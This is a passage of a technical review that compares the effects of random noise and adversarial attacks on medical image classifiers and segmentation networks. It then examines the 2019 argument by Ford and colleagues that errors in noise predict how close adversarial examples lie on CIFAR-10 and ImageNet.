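- Type C enlarges one structure and leaves the others alone.

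Type A required the largest change to the scan, with an MSE of 0.004, compared with 0.002 for Types B and C. All attacks came from independently trained networks, including one with the same architecture as the network under test.

For comparison, the researchers added Gaussian noise to the skin images and Rician noise to the brain scans. They set the noise level so that the noisy images were as similar to the originals as the attacked images were, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.97 to 0.99.

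### Scores under noise and under attack

The table gives accuracy for the classifiers and the average Dice score for the segmentation networks. The attack score is the mean over three attacks and three source networks. The losses are differences from the clean score, in percentage points.

| Network | Clean | Noise | Attacks | Loss to noise | Loss to attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.710 | 0.693 | 0.641 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
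| InceptionV4 | 0.810 | 0.761 | 0.633 | 4.9 | 17.7 |
| MobileNet | 0.800 | 0.647 | 0.564 | 15.3 | 23.6 |
| SegNet | 0.842 | 0.595 | 0.470 | 24.7 | 37.2 |
| UNet | 0.862 | 0.759 | 0.453 | 10.3 | 40.9 |
| DenseNet | 0.861 | 0.848 | 0.667 | 1.3 | 19.4 |

Paschali and colleagues print the loss to attacks as a "% drop", but their figures are also in percentage points. UNet's 40.92 is the difference between 0.862 and 0.453, which is 47% of its clean score. (For MobileNet they print 24.55, although their scores give 23.6.)

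All six networks scored lower under the average attack than under noise. DenseNet's score fell by about one point under Rician noise and 19 under attacks, while UNet's fell by 10 under noise and 41 under attacks. A high score under noise therefore did not guarantee a high score under attacks with a similar SSIM.

However, noise lowered MobileNet's score by 15 points and SegNet's by 25. When Paschali and colleagues argue that noise and adversarial perturbations are different, they cite the small drops for UNet and DenseNet under Rician noise but leave out the much larger drop for SegNet.

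### Networks that change places

UNet scored 16 points higher than SegNet under noise but about 2 points lower under attack. A tester who chose between them by their scores under noise would have picked UNet, which did slightly worse under attack. To show how consistent this reversal was, each row of the table gives one network's Dice scores against attacks computed on the three source networks.

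| Attack | Network tested | Source: SegNet | Source: UNet | Source: DenseNet | Noise, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | SegNet | 0.277 | 0.272 | 0.309 | 0.595 |
| Type A | UNet | 0.248 | 0.434 | 0.258 | 0.759 |
| Type A | DenseNet | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.415 | 0.848 |
| Type B | SegNet | 0.397 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 0.595 |
| Type B | UNet | 0.364 | 0.434 | 0.368 | 0.759 |
| Type B | DenseNet | 0.749 | 0.721 | 0.563 | 0.848 |
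| Type C | SegNet | 0.669 | 0.702 | 0.705 | 0.595 |
| Type C | UNet | 0.636 | 0.653 | 0.677 | 0.759 |
| Type C | DenseNet | 0.819 | 0.791 | 0.814 | 0.848 |

UNet scored lower than SegNet against the same attack from the same source in eight of nine cases. The exception is the Type A attack computed on another UNet. UNet's score in that case, 0.434, is the same as its Type B score from that source. This could be a copying error, but UNet's nine scores average 0.452, close to the printed average of 0.453. DenseNet is the only source whose architecture differs from both networks, and UNet scored 3 to 6 points lower than SegNet against its attacks.

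This is reasonable evidence that UNet's large advantage under noise disappeared under attack. It is weaker evidence that UNet was worse than SegNet, because all nine comparisons use the same five or six volumes. Paschali and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs.

InceptionV3 and InceptionV4 also rank differently under noise and under attack, but the evidence for this is weak. InceptionV4 led by 7 points under noise and trailed by 0.8 points under attack, a gap of about 5 images in a test set of 650. InceptionV4 also started 10 points ahead on clean images, so InceptionV3 was more robust on both tests when measured by points lost.

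The order of the two Inceptions also depends on the attack, as the accuracies show:

| Attack | Network tested | Source: InceptionV3 | Source: InceptionV4 | Source: MobileNet | Noise, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | InceptionV3 | 0.449 | 0.548 | 0.567 | 0.693 |
| FGSM | InceptionV4 | 0.429 | 0.411 | 0.451 | 0.761 |
| FGSM | MobileNet | 0.335 | 0.275 | 0.213 | 0.647 |
| DeepFool | InceptionV3 | 0.729 | 0.707 | 0.664 | 0.693 |
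| DeepFool | InceptionV4 | 0.743 | 0.768 | 0.697 | 0.761 |
| DeepFool | MobileNet | 0.726 | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.647 |
| Saliency map | InceptionV3 | 0.738 | 0.701 | 0.669 | 0.693 |
| Saliency map | InceptionV4 | 0.735 | 0.778 | 0.683 | 0.761 |
| Saliency map | MobileNet | 0.732 | 0.735 | 0.661 | 0.647 |

InceptionV3 did better than InceptionV4 against FGSM, with an average of 0.521 compared with 0.430, but did worse on average against DeepFool and the saliency-map attack. InceptionV3 did better overall only because its lead on FGSM was larger than its combined deficit on the other two attacks.

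### Attacks that did less harm than noise

In 15 of the 54 combinations of attack, source and tested network, the network scored higher under attack than under noise. Twelve of these are DeepFool or saliency-map attacks on the skin classifiers. MobileNet scored between 0.661 and 0.735 under these two attacks, whatever their source, and 0.647 under Gaussian noise. InceptionV3 averaged 0.701 under the attacks and 0.693 under noise. Only InceptionV4 did worse under the attacks than under noise, at 0.734 compared with 0.761.

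For skin images, the finding that attacks are harder than noise therefore depends almost entirely on FGSM. This is likely because DeepFool stops just past the source network's decision boundary, and another network's boundary may lie slightly further away. FGSM's fixed step can go well past the source network's boundary.

InceptionV3 was more accurate on some attacked images than on clean ones. Its accuracy was 0.710 on clean images, but 0.729 on images attacked with DeepFool and 0.738 on images attacked with the saliency-map method, both through another InceptionV3. This is possible because a transferred perturbation can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it suggests that differences of two or three percentage points in these tables mean little.

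The other three cases are Type C attacks on SegNet. SegNet scored between 0.669 and 0.705 against these attacks and 0.595 under Rician noise. A Type C attack is designed to enlarge only one structure, but the reported Dice score is an average over all structures. Even a completely successful attack could leave most of that average intact, so a high score does not mean that the attack failed.

The attack scores also depend on the choice of source networks. In *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack*, Deem, Goodman and colleagues (2026) transferred FGSM attacks between several ResNet-derived classifiers of brain tumour MRI. One classifier, Dilation3, lost 6 to 11% of its accuracy to attacks computed on the BrainNeXt family of networks. On reduced-size images, it lost about 32% to attacks computed on BrainNet, a more similar network. The 2018 experiment's average over three sources could therefore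 change considerably with different ones.

White-box attacks would probably have lowered the scores in the 2018 experiment further.

### Equal SSIM and unequal norms

Paschali and colleagues matched noise and attacks by SSIM "for fairness", so their norms are not matched. If intensities run from 0 to 1, the MSEs reported for the attacks, 0.002 to 0.004, correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.045 to 0.063 per pixel, or 11 to 16 grey levels out of 256. They report neither the MSE nor the standard deviation of the noise.

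The SSIM formula gives a rough idea of how strong the noise could have been. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the constants that stabilise the formula are usually 0.0001 for the brightness factor and 0.0009 for the pattern factor.

- Take a patch of tissue where the intensities have a standard deviation of 0.1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 reduces the SSIM of this patch to $0.0209/0.0213$, or about 0.98.
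- In a black background, SSIM is much more sensitive. Rician noise with $s = 0.0016$ raises the mean there from 0 to 0.002, which is invisible, but the brightness factor falls to $0.0001/0.000104$, or 0.96. If half of the image is black and the SSIM of the other half stays close to 1, the average is again about 0.98.

The attacks would thus have been at least twice as large as the noise if only tissue counted, and more than 20 times as large if the noise also covered a black background. These figures depend on assumptions about the intensity scale and the images, but the attacks are larger in both cases. An attack can have a high SSIM and a large MSE if it shifts the brightness of whole areas, which SSIM barely penalises. Part of the gap between noise and attacks in the 2018 experiment may therefore be due to the attacks' larger size.

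SSIM and the norms also gave conflicting results in a test on ultrasound images. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) attacked a UNet without using its gradients. They tested up to 500 distortions with random components on each clip and kept the most damaging. One kind of distortion concentrated noise near the edge of the nodule, and the other scrambled part of the image's frequency content.

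| Distortion | SSIM | L2 norm | L-infinity norm | Loss in Dice score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise near the edge | 0.94 | 5.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 (0.22 to 0.36) |
| Frequency scrambling | 0.82 | 5.0 | 0.09 | 0.11 (0.08 to 0.14) |

The noise near the edge did much more harm, although it was the smaller change by SSIM. It was the larger change by either norm, which makes its greater effect less surprising. The intervals also help in judging the 2018 experiment. With 31 test clips, the interval for the more damaging distortion is 0.14 wide. Paschali and colleagues had at most a fifth as many test volumes, although whole brains probably vary less than thyroid nodules.

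*Robustifying deep networks* reports a similar disagreement for brain tumours. *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) tested three versions of FGSM, which lowered the Dice score for the whole tumour by 27%, 48% and 35%. The changes to the scans looked measurable by SSIM and PSNR but small by root-mean-square error. (PSNR is itself a rescaled MSE, so part of that contrast comes from the choice of scale.)

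SSIM is a better substitute for a norm when all the changes are of the same kind. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran seven gradient-based attacks on medical images, all with the same type of L-infinity limit. For the vision transformers they tested, SSIM and the L2 norm had a rank correlation of -0.97, so larger changes almost always had a lower SSIM. Neither measure correlated much with attack success. That last result is hard to interpret, because the researchers did not train the networks on the medical images and most attacks on the transformers succeeded anyway.

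### What the embedding plot can show

Paschali and colleagues also illustrate the difference between noise and attacks with a plot of embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent an image internally, usually taken from one of the last layers. They used the t-SNE method to plot InceptionV3's embeddings of clean, noisy and FGSM-attacked images from three classes in two dimensions.

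The t-SNE method converts the distances between embeddings into neighbour probabilities, which are high for close pairs and almost zero for distant ones. It then arranges points on a plane so that the neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as well as possible. Points that are close together on the plot usually have similar embeddings. Cluster sizes and the distances between clusters are much less reliable, because distant pairs have little influence on the arrangement.

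On the plot, the noisy images lie close to the clean ones, while the attacked images have moved towards other classes. Paschali and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that adversarial perturbations do not behave like noise. But a classifier computes its predicted label from the embedding, so an image whose label changes must have a different embedding. The plot therefore adds little evidence beyond the accuracy scores.

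The combination of InceptionV3 and FGSM is the most favourable to the hypothesis, because InceptionV3 lost only 1.7 points to noise, the least of the three classifiers, and FGSM was the only attack that consistently did more harm than noise. MobileNet lost 15 points to noise, so noise must have moved many of its images towards other classes as well.

The two visual examples have the same limitation. InceptionV3 misclassified a photograph of a melanoma with high confidence after each attack, while Gaussian noise only reduced its confidence in the right answer. DenseNet's segmentation of a brain scan hardly changed under Rician noise but was wrong after every attack. Noise reduced DenseNet's performance less than that of the other segmentation networks, so the same example with SegNet would probably have looked quite different.

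### Noise with the same norm as the attack

A tester can separate the effect of a perturbation's direction from the effect of its size by comparing the perturbation with noise of exactly the same norm. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020), Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues made this noise by moving the perturbation's pixel values to random positions, then added it to the same image. Shuffling leaves the L2 norm, the L-infinity norm and the MSE unchanged but destroys the pattern that misleads the network. Bortsova and colleagues used this control instead of the Gaussian noise that Paschali and colleagues had used, to make sure that both changes had the same size.

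Their test sets contained 10,644 photographs of the retina, 25,596 chest X-rays and 32,768 patches of lymph node tissue. They attacked Inception-v3 and Densenet-121 networks with perturbations transferred from other networks. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Image intensities range from -1 to 1, so a perturbation limit $\epsilon$ of 0.02 is 1% of the full range.

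| Images | Clean | FGSM, $\epsilon$ = 0.02 | Shuffled | FGSM, $\epsilon$ = 0.06 | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lymph node | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

At $\epsilon = 0.02$ the attack reduced the AUC to near or below chance, while the shuffled version had almost no effect. Even an attack with $\epsilon = 0.01$ did more harm than shuffled noise with $\epsilon = 0.06$ on all three kinds of image. On retina photographs, for example, the AUC was 0.56 under the smaller attack and 0.73 under the larger noise. This is strong evidence, at least for classifiers, that the direction of the change causes most of the damage, a question that the SSIM matching left open.

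Bortsova and colleagues also criticise the earlier medical studies, including the 2018 experiment, for not tuning the size of their attacks and not reporting all attack parameters. They note that SSIM has no accepted threshold below which people notice a change. In their own images, an attack with $\epsilon = 0.02$ was faintly visible on chest X-rays but almost imperceptible on the other two kinds of image.

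A norm-matched test on brain MRI gave an even sharper contrast. In *From Classification to Clinical Trust*, Pagonis, Plomaritis and colleagues (2026) trained a 3D network to distinguish glioma from meningioma, two types of brain tumour. They attacked it with white-box FGSM and compared the effect with that of changes of the same magnitude in random directions. The limit $\epsilon$ is measured in standard deviations of each scan's intensities.

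| $\epsilon$ | Gliomas with a changed answer | Meningiomas with a changed answer | Changed answers under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.7% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 33.9% | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 53.7% | 98.5% | 0% |

The reported counts imply that the test covered the 420 scans that the network had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. This selection makes noise less likely to change the network's answers, because it leaves out the scans most likely to lie near the decision boundary. Noise changed none of the 420 answers at any level, so for scans of this kind, the true rate of changed answers at each level is below about 0.7% with 95% confidence.

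The result is consistent with the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for linear classifiers. Each input has about 8.4 million values (four volumes of 128 by 128 by 128), so the factor here is about 2,900. The tests with random noise also did not show that the answers for meningiomas were much easier to change than those for gliomas.

Noise with the same norm as an attack is a good control for finding out why the attack works, but it is a poor measure of noise robustness in practice because it is usually far weaker than the noise in a poor scan. Pagonis and colleagues added noise of at most 5% of a standard deviation, so their test can't show whether the network tolerates realistic scanner noise.

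Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, made a similar comparison for universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change a network's answer on most images. They tested seven architectures on skin photographs, chest X-rays and OCT scans (cross-sections of the retina). For each pattern, they also generated a random one of the same norm.

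The universal perturbations changed the answer on 88 to 95% of skin images when their L2 norm was 4% of the average image's, while random patterns with the same norm changed it on 5 to 17%. On chest X-rays, the universal perturbations changed 49 to 82% of answers and the random patterns 2 to 7%. On OCT scans, with a norm of 6%, the ranges were 50 to 73% and 0.2 to 1.4%. Attackers don't need medical images to find universal perturbations. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* reports that perturbations computed from everyday photographs changed about 80% of answers on skin images and 50% on chest X-rays at the 4% limit.

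All three norm-matched comparisons with random noise tested classifiers, so they confirm the main finding of the 2018 experiment for classification but not for segmentation, where Paschali and colleagues found the largest differences between noise and attacks.

### Whether attacks are the better benchmark

Paschali and colleagues argue that attacks are better than noise for evaluating a network at its limits, because noise distributions can't represent outliers and ambiguous cases. They add that generating attacks is much cheaper than collecting and labeling a sufficiently diverse test set, but acknowledge that adversarial examples may not occur in naturally acquired images.

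The experiment supports the view that attacks are, on average, a harder test than random noise. A harder test is better only if it predicts the failures that matter to the user, and the experiment did not test whether attack scores predict performance on real outliers, such as unusual anatomy or scans from another hospital. For a hospital concerned mainly about a noisy scanner, the relevant result is that UNet lost 10 points to Rician noise and SegNet lost 25. This smaller loss is no reason to prefer UNet if the main concern is deliberate manipulation.

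Paschali and colleagues make two recommendations, and tests with noise alone would have led to both. They prefer InceptionV4 to MobileNet because the two have similar accuracy on clean images but different accuracy under attack. The gap is 7 points under attack and 11 under noise, so noise separates them more clearly. They also recommend DenseNet over UNet, which has almost the same score on clean images. DenseNet leads UNet by 21 points under attack and 9 under noise, and it beats both other segmentation networks in every attack result. Attacks changed the conclusion only for the choice between SegNet and UNet.

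The conclusions about architecture are weaker still. Paschali and colleagues suggest that skip connections and dense blocks make segmentation networks more robust, and that depth seems to do the same for classifiers. But UNet has skip connections and did no better under attack than SegNet, which has none. DenseNet's advantage may come from its dense blocks or from another difference, and three networks per task are too few to tell which.

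Testing more networks would better show how often noise and attacks rank networks differently. The scores of Hirano and colleagues allow a rough check with seven networks per dataset. A rank correlation of 1 means that universal perturbations and random patterns rank the networks' vulnerability in the same order, and -1 means that the orders are reversed. With L2-limited patterns, the correlation is 0.88 for skin images, -0.13 for chest X-rays and -0.81 for OCT scans. For skin images, it falls to 0.54 with L-infinity-limited patterns.

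These correlations are imprecise. On OCT scans, random patterns changed so few answers that the networks differ by about one percentage point. On chest X-rays, the attack made two of the networks assign almost all images to a single class. The two classes were equally common, so this capped those networks' share of changed answers near 50%. Random patterns changed a substantial number of answers only on the skin images, where the networks that made more errors under noise were generally also more vulnerable to attack.

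## Predicting adversarial examples from errors in noise: the 2019 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments

Ford and colleagues at Google Brain argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples come from the same set of misclassified inputs. They compared attacks with noise of a much larger norm. Noise with the same norm as an attack changes few answers, which makes the two kinds of error look unrelated. If a network mislabels even 1% of the noisy copies of an image, an adversarial example should lie about as close to the image as the ones attacks find, and no strange decision boundary is needed to explain it.

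### The half-space formula

Suppose the decision boundary near a clean image $x$ is flat, so that the errors fill the half-space beyond it. The boundary is at distance $r$ from $x$, and a tester adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of the image's $n$ pixel values.

Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, because movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it. Let $u$ be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, pointing from the image toward it. Noise values $z_1, \dots, z_n$ move the image along $u$ by $\sum_i u_i z_i$. This sum of independent Gaussian values is itself Gaussian, with variance $s^2 \sum_i u_i^2 = s^2$. The movement toward the boundary therefore has standard deviation $s$, however many pixels there are.

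The network is wrong when this movement exceeds $r$, which happens with probability $p = \Phi(-r/s)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. Solving for the distance gives

$$d(x,E) = r = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

If the error rate is 1% at $s = 0.1$, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about -2.33. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical noisy copy is at distance $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or 5.54, which is 24 times as far. With only three values, a typical noisy copy would be at distance 0.17. The length of the noise grows with the number of dimensions, but the distance to the nearest error stays the same.

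The distance also grows very slowly as the error rate falls. At $s = 0.1$, the nearest error is 0.13 away when the error rate is 10%, and 0.31 away when it is 0.1%. To double the distance from 0.23, the network would have to cut its error rate from 1% to about 1.6 in a million. The formula would therefore lead us to expect roughly what happened with DenseNet on brain MRI, which lost a point or two of accuracy to noise and many more to attacks.

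Tests with norm-matched noise can't detect this connection. If the decision boundary is flat and 0.23 away from a CIFAR-10 image, adding noise of the same length would cause an error less than once in $10^{600}$ draws.

Engineers use the same relation in reverse to estimate how often a structure will fail. *Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) describes the first-order reliability method, which finds the failure point nearest to the normal state, treats the boundary there as flat and computes the failure probability as $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the distance to that point in standard deviations. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) works through a case with $\beta = 2.74$ and a failure probability of 0.3%. According to the same paper, the method is less accurate when the system is strongly nonlinear, when there are several nearest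 failure points, or when the boundary curves sharply near the failure point. All three conditions could occur in a neural network.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015), an early application to networks, also predicted error rates from distances. It searched along the gradient for the smallest change that altered a digit classifier's answer, then used the sizes of those changes to predict the classifier's error rate under Gaussian noise of 0.1 and 0.3. The paper reports that the predictions fitted the measured rates well.

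### Measured and predicted distances

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks. Three classified CIFAR-10 images: an ordinary network, one trained on images with random noise added (noise training), and the network that Mądry and colleagues hardened by adversarial training. Adversarial training uses images with adversarial perturbations that are recomputed as the network learns. The other two were Inception v3 networks for ImageNet, one with noise training and one without.

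The 2019 experiments measured, for each test image, the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies caused an error. A PGD search then started from the clean image and recorded the nearest error it found, up to an L2 distance of 1. On a plot of medians over groups of 50 images, most points lay close to the line for a flat decision boundary, so adversarial examples were about as close to the clean images as the errors in noise implied.

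The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors farther away than predicted. Its boundary may have been farther away, or PGD may have missed closer errors. Noise training and adversarial training each increased the distance to the nearest error and the noise level needed for a 1% error rate. Noise training had the larger effect on the noise level, and adversarial training had the larger effect on the distance.

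Agreement between medians can hide large differences between images. Ford and colleagues give enough detail to check a few single cases:

| Case | Noise level $s$ | Errors in noise | Predicted distance | Distance found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mislabeled as a frog | 0.04 | 0.21% | 0.081 | 0.159 |
| CIFAR-10, appendix example | 0.05 | 1.7% | 0.106 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet panda, mislabeled as a miniature poodle | 0.08 | 0.1% | 0.246 | 0.189 |

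(The prediction in the middle row applies the formula to the reported error rate. In the first row, the printed figures disagree. An error rate of 0.21% gives a distance of 0.115, while 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%.)

The formula is right to within a factor of two in these cases, which is impressive given that a typical noisy copy of the panda image lies at a distance of 31. But an attack that allowed any wrong class found a much closer error, at a distance of 0.024, where the model labeled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur. If the boundary were flat there, noise at $s = 0.08$ would produce an error on 38% of draws. Ford and colleagues don't report how often noise produced the indri label, so it's unclear whether this error fits their account.

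Two-dimensional slices through the input space offer more direct evidence. In the main examples, an error found by noise and one found by PGD lay in the same connected region, whose edge looked nearly straight. For one CIFAR-10 image, the researchers also averaged many noisy copies that the model had misclassified. The model still misclassified the average, which lay only 0.33 from the clean image, compared with about 2.8 for a typical noisy copy. Averaging cancels the differences between random draws, so the noise errors must have had a direction in common. The procedure in effect builds an adversarial perturbation from random noise without using a gradient.

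In some other slices, noise and PGD led to different wrong classes. In a slice through two noise errors, the boundary did not come near the clean image.

### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The formula assumes a flat boundary, but a related theorem needs no assumption about the network. Let $p$ be the share of noisy copies of an image that fall in the error set $E$, with $p$ below one half. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most

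$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

with equality when $E$ is a half-space. Of all error sets with the same error rate, a half-space keeps the typical noisy copy farthest from an error.

A case with a single pixel value shows why. Suppose 1% of draws are errors. If they are all the draws above $2.33s$, the median draw is 0, which is $2.33s$ from the nearest error. If they are instead the draws above $2.58s$ and those below $-2.58s$, most negative draws are closer to an error, and the median distance falls to $1.90s$.

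The inequality applies to noisy copies because it concerns probabilities under the noise distribution. The clean image is a single point, and in high dimensions almost no noisy copy lands near it. A CIFAR-10 network could, for example, classify every input within 5.71 of a particular clean image correctly and every input beyond that distance incorrectly. At $s = 0.1$, about 1% of noisy copies lie beyond that distance. A typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the clean image and therefore only 0.17 from an error, which is within the bound of 0.23. The clean image is 5.71 from the nearest error, about 25 times as far as the half-space formula predicts.

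The theorem therefore proves that noisy images have adversarial examples close by. The same claim about clean images rests on the measurements with PGD.

Ford and colleagues also measured how close networks come to the bound. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from every copy and took the median distance to the errors found. For all five networks, this distance was already near the maximum that the error rate allowed. Robustness around noisy images could therefore improve only if the error rate in noise fell, which is mostly how adversarial training had improved it on CIFAR-10.

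Large distances require error rates close to zero. Even with severe noise of $s = 0.6$, the error rate must be below $10^{-15}$ for the bound to allow a distance of 5, and changes shorter than 5 are almost imperceptible on ImageNet images. Trained networks have much higher error rates. A CIFAR-10 network trained and tested at $s = 0.15$ correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

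*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proved a similar theorem for ordinary test errors, on synthetic data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. The best possible error set there is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut. Real photographs have no such simple distribution, but Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to them and so obtained a distribution for which an exact theorem exists.

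### Noise as a check on hidden gradients

In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that a number of published defences worked by making the attacker's gradients useless. Rounding pixel values to a few levels, for example, makes the output constant over small steps, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no gradient to follow. The errors remain, and an attacker who estimates the gradient another way can find them.

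Random noise doesn't use gradients, so hiding a network's gradients cannot improve its accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several of the broken ImageNet defences in Gaussian noise, including reduced bit depth, JPEG compression, pixel deflection, denoising, and random resizing and padding. None improved accuracy, but training on noise did. They conclude that this test, which takes little computation, would have revealed the defences' weakness before publication.

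A defence fails the check if it seems to push errors far away but leaves the error rate in noise unchanged. This is a warning sign, because the result contradicts the half-space formula, and it is more likely that the search missed nearby errors than that the network has an unusual decision boundary. Passing is weaker evidence, because a network can do well in noise and still have errors nearby. A network can also fail the check and still be robust to small perturbations, as one trained on handwritten digits was.

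### Noise training and adversarial training on CIFAR-10

If the two kinds of error have a common source, training against one should help against the other. Ford and colleagues found that training on noise moderately improved accuracy under PGD attack, though less than adversarial training did.

To test the reverse, they used CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five levels of severity. They left out Gaussian noise because one of the networks had been trained on it. The noise-trained network in this table was trained with noise levels drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. The table shows accuracies in percent, and the group averages are calculated from the scores for individual corruptions.

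| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 |
| Speckle, shot and impulse noise | 58.5 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
| Five kinds of blur | 74.6 | 76.5 | 81.8 |
| Most severe fog | 76.6 | 38.0 | 44.2 |
| Most severe contrast change | 85.7 | 19.4 | 55.3 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy on the three kinds of noise by 19 points, although the network had never trained on them. Ford and colleagues' account predicts this improvement, which is good evidence that attacks exploit at least some of the errors the network makes in noise.

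The overall scores exaggerate how broadly either method helped. On the 12 corruptions that remain after excluding the three kinds of noise, noise training averaged 79.4%, slightly below the 80.7% for ordinary training, while adversarial training averaged 81.8%. A network trained on more noise, at levels up to 0.4, scored 74.7% overall, below the ordinary network.

Under severe contrast change, noise training lowered accuracy by 66 points and adversarial training lowered it by 30. Perhaps a network that has learned to ignore faint variations also ignores a faint picture, but Ford and colleagues do not test this explanation. They take the result as a reason to test networks on many distortions, since tests with small perturbations or random noise would not have revealed the failure.

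Noise training could also lose its benefit after a change that people barely notice. An Inception v3 network trained on noise correctly classified 57% of ImageNet pictures with the most severe Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise directly, but only 10% of the published versions of those pictures, which differ by JPEG compression. The changes from compression were not designed to mislead the network, and they do not closely resemble independent Gaussian noise.

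### The MNIST exception

Ford and colleagues report one network that does not fit their account. It is the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues hardened by adversarial training. In most kinds of random distortion, it did much worse than an ordinary network:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Pepper noise (random pixels turned black) | 81.4% | 27.5% |
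| Gaussian noise, $s = 0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Gaussian noise along the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random shifts of pixel positions | 89.5% | 93.2% |

Handwritten digits are almost pure black and white, so a network can learn to apply a threshold that turns dark greys into black and light greys into white. The threshold removes any perturbation that changes each pixel by less than a fixed limit, which was 0.3 in this network's training. Pepper noise changes fewer pixels but turns them fully black, so the threshold doesn't remove it. Gaussian noise with $s = 0.3$ changes about a third of the pixels by more than the limit.

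A threshold makes the network's response far from linear, so the half-space formula no longer applies. If every image had the average error rate in Gaussian noise, the formula would predict that the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 0.56 for the ordinary network and 0.23 for the hardened one. But an L2 change of 0.23 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.23, and for most images even strong attacks found no error when they could change every pixel by up to 0.3. The prediction is wrong for those images unless the attacks missed errors within that range.

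Adversarial training can thus improve robustness to small perturbations while reducing robustness to noise. Ford and colleagues treat MNIST as a special case because few datasets allow such a simple trick. They also conclude that a defence can overfit to one way of measuring the size of a change.

### Later tests of the half-space picture

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tested noise training with almost unlimited data. They generated 66 million small images of curves and trained a network to classify whether each curve crossed itself. When trained without noise, the network had 98.75% accuracy on clean test images, but only 12.86% under a PGD attack with an L2 limit of 0.15. Training with noise of $s = 0.08$ raised accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%.

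This is a much larger gain than Ford and colleagues saw on photographs, and it fits their account. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error can be farther than 0.15 from an image only if noise at $s = 0.08$ causes errors on fewer than 3% of draws. Networks trained on 50,000 photographs rarely reach such a low error rate on new images, and training on 66 million exact labels makes it easier. Attacks still did far more harm than noise of the same length. At twice the resolution, with the attack scaled to the same change per pixel, accuracy fell to 88.52%, so Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely.

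Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested the flatness assumption in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest error to each. They then searched again, allowing only directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, and repeated this up to 50 times. For the ordinary network, 98% of correctly classified images had an error within 0.25 in the first direction, and 89% had one in the tenth.

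Paiton and colleagues conclude that errors are neither isolated points nor sharp spikes. This finding supports Ford and colleagues' description of errors as broad regions and counts against explanations such as the dimple model. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the dimple model relies on high curvature or sharp corners near the data.

But a single half-space cannot explain their result. If the boundary were one flat surface, every direction at right angles to the shortest path would run parallel to it and never reach an error. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine such surfaces around each image, one per wrong class, so at most nine directions could reach an error. Errors in the tenth direction and beyond mean that the boundary bends, or that errors surround the image on more sides than a linear classifier would allow.

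The formula's prediction can be fairly close even when its assumption of a single flat boundary is badly wrong. Suppose that 50 flat boundaries, all at right angles to each other, lie at the same distance from an image and together cause errors on 1% of noise draws. Each boundary then causes errors on about 0.02% of draws, so it lies $3.5s$ from the image. The formula predicts $2.3s$, which is a third too short.

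Curvature could cause larger errors in the formula's predictions, and Paiton and colleagues measured that as well. The boundary curved less along random directions than along the adversarial directions they had found. Noise moves an image in random directions, so this may partly explain why the formula works. In the 2019 experiments, the formula fitted adversarially trained networks worst, although Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter, which might be expected to improve the fit. The two studies used different networks, and curvature at the nearest errors is weak evidence about the boundary at the much greater distances that noise reaches.

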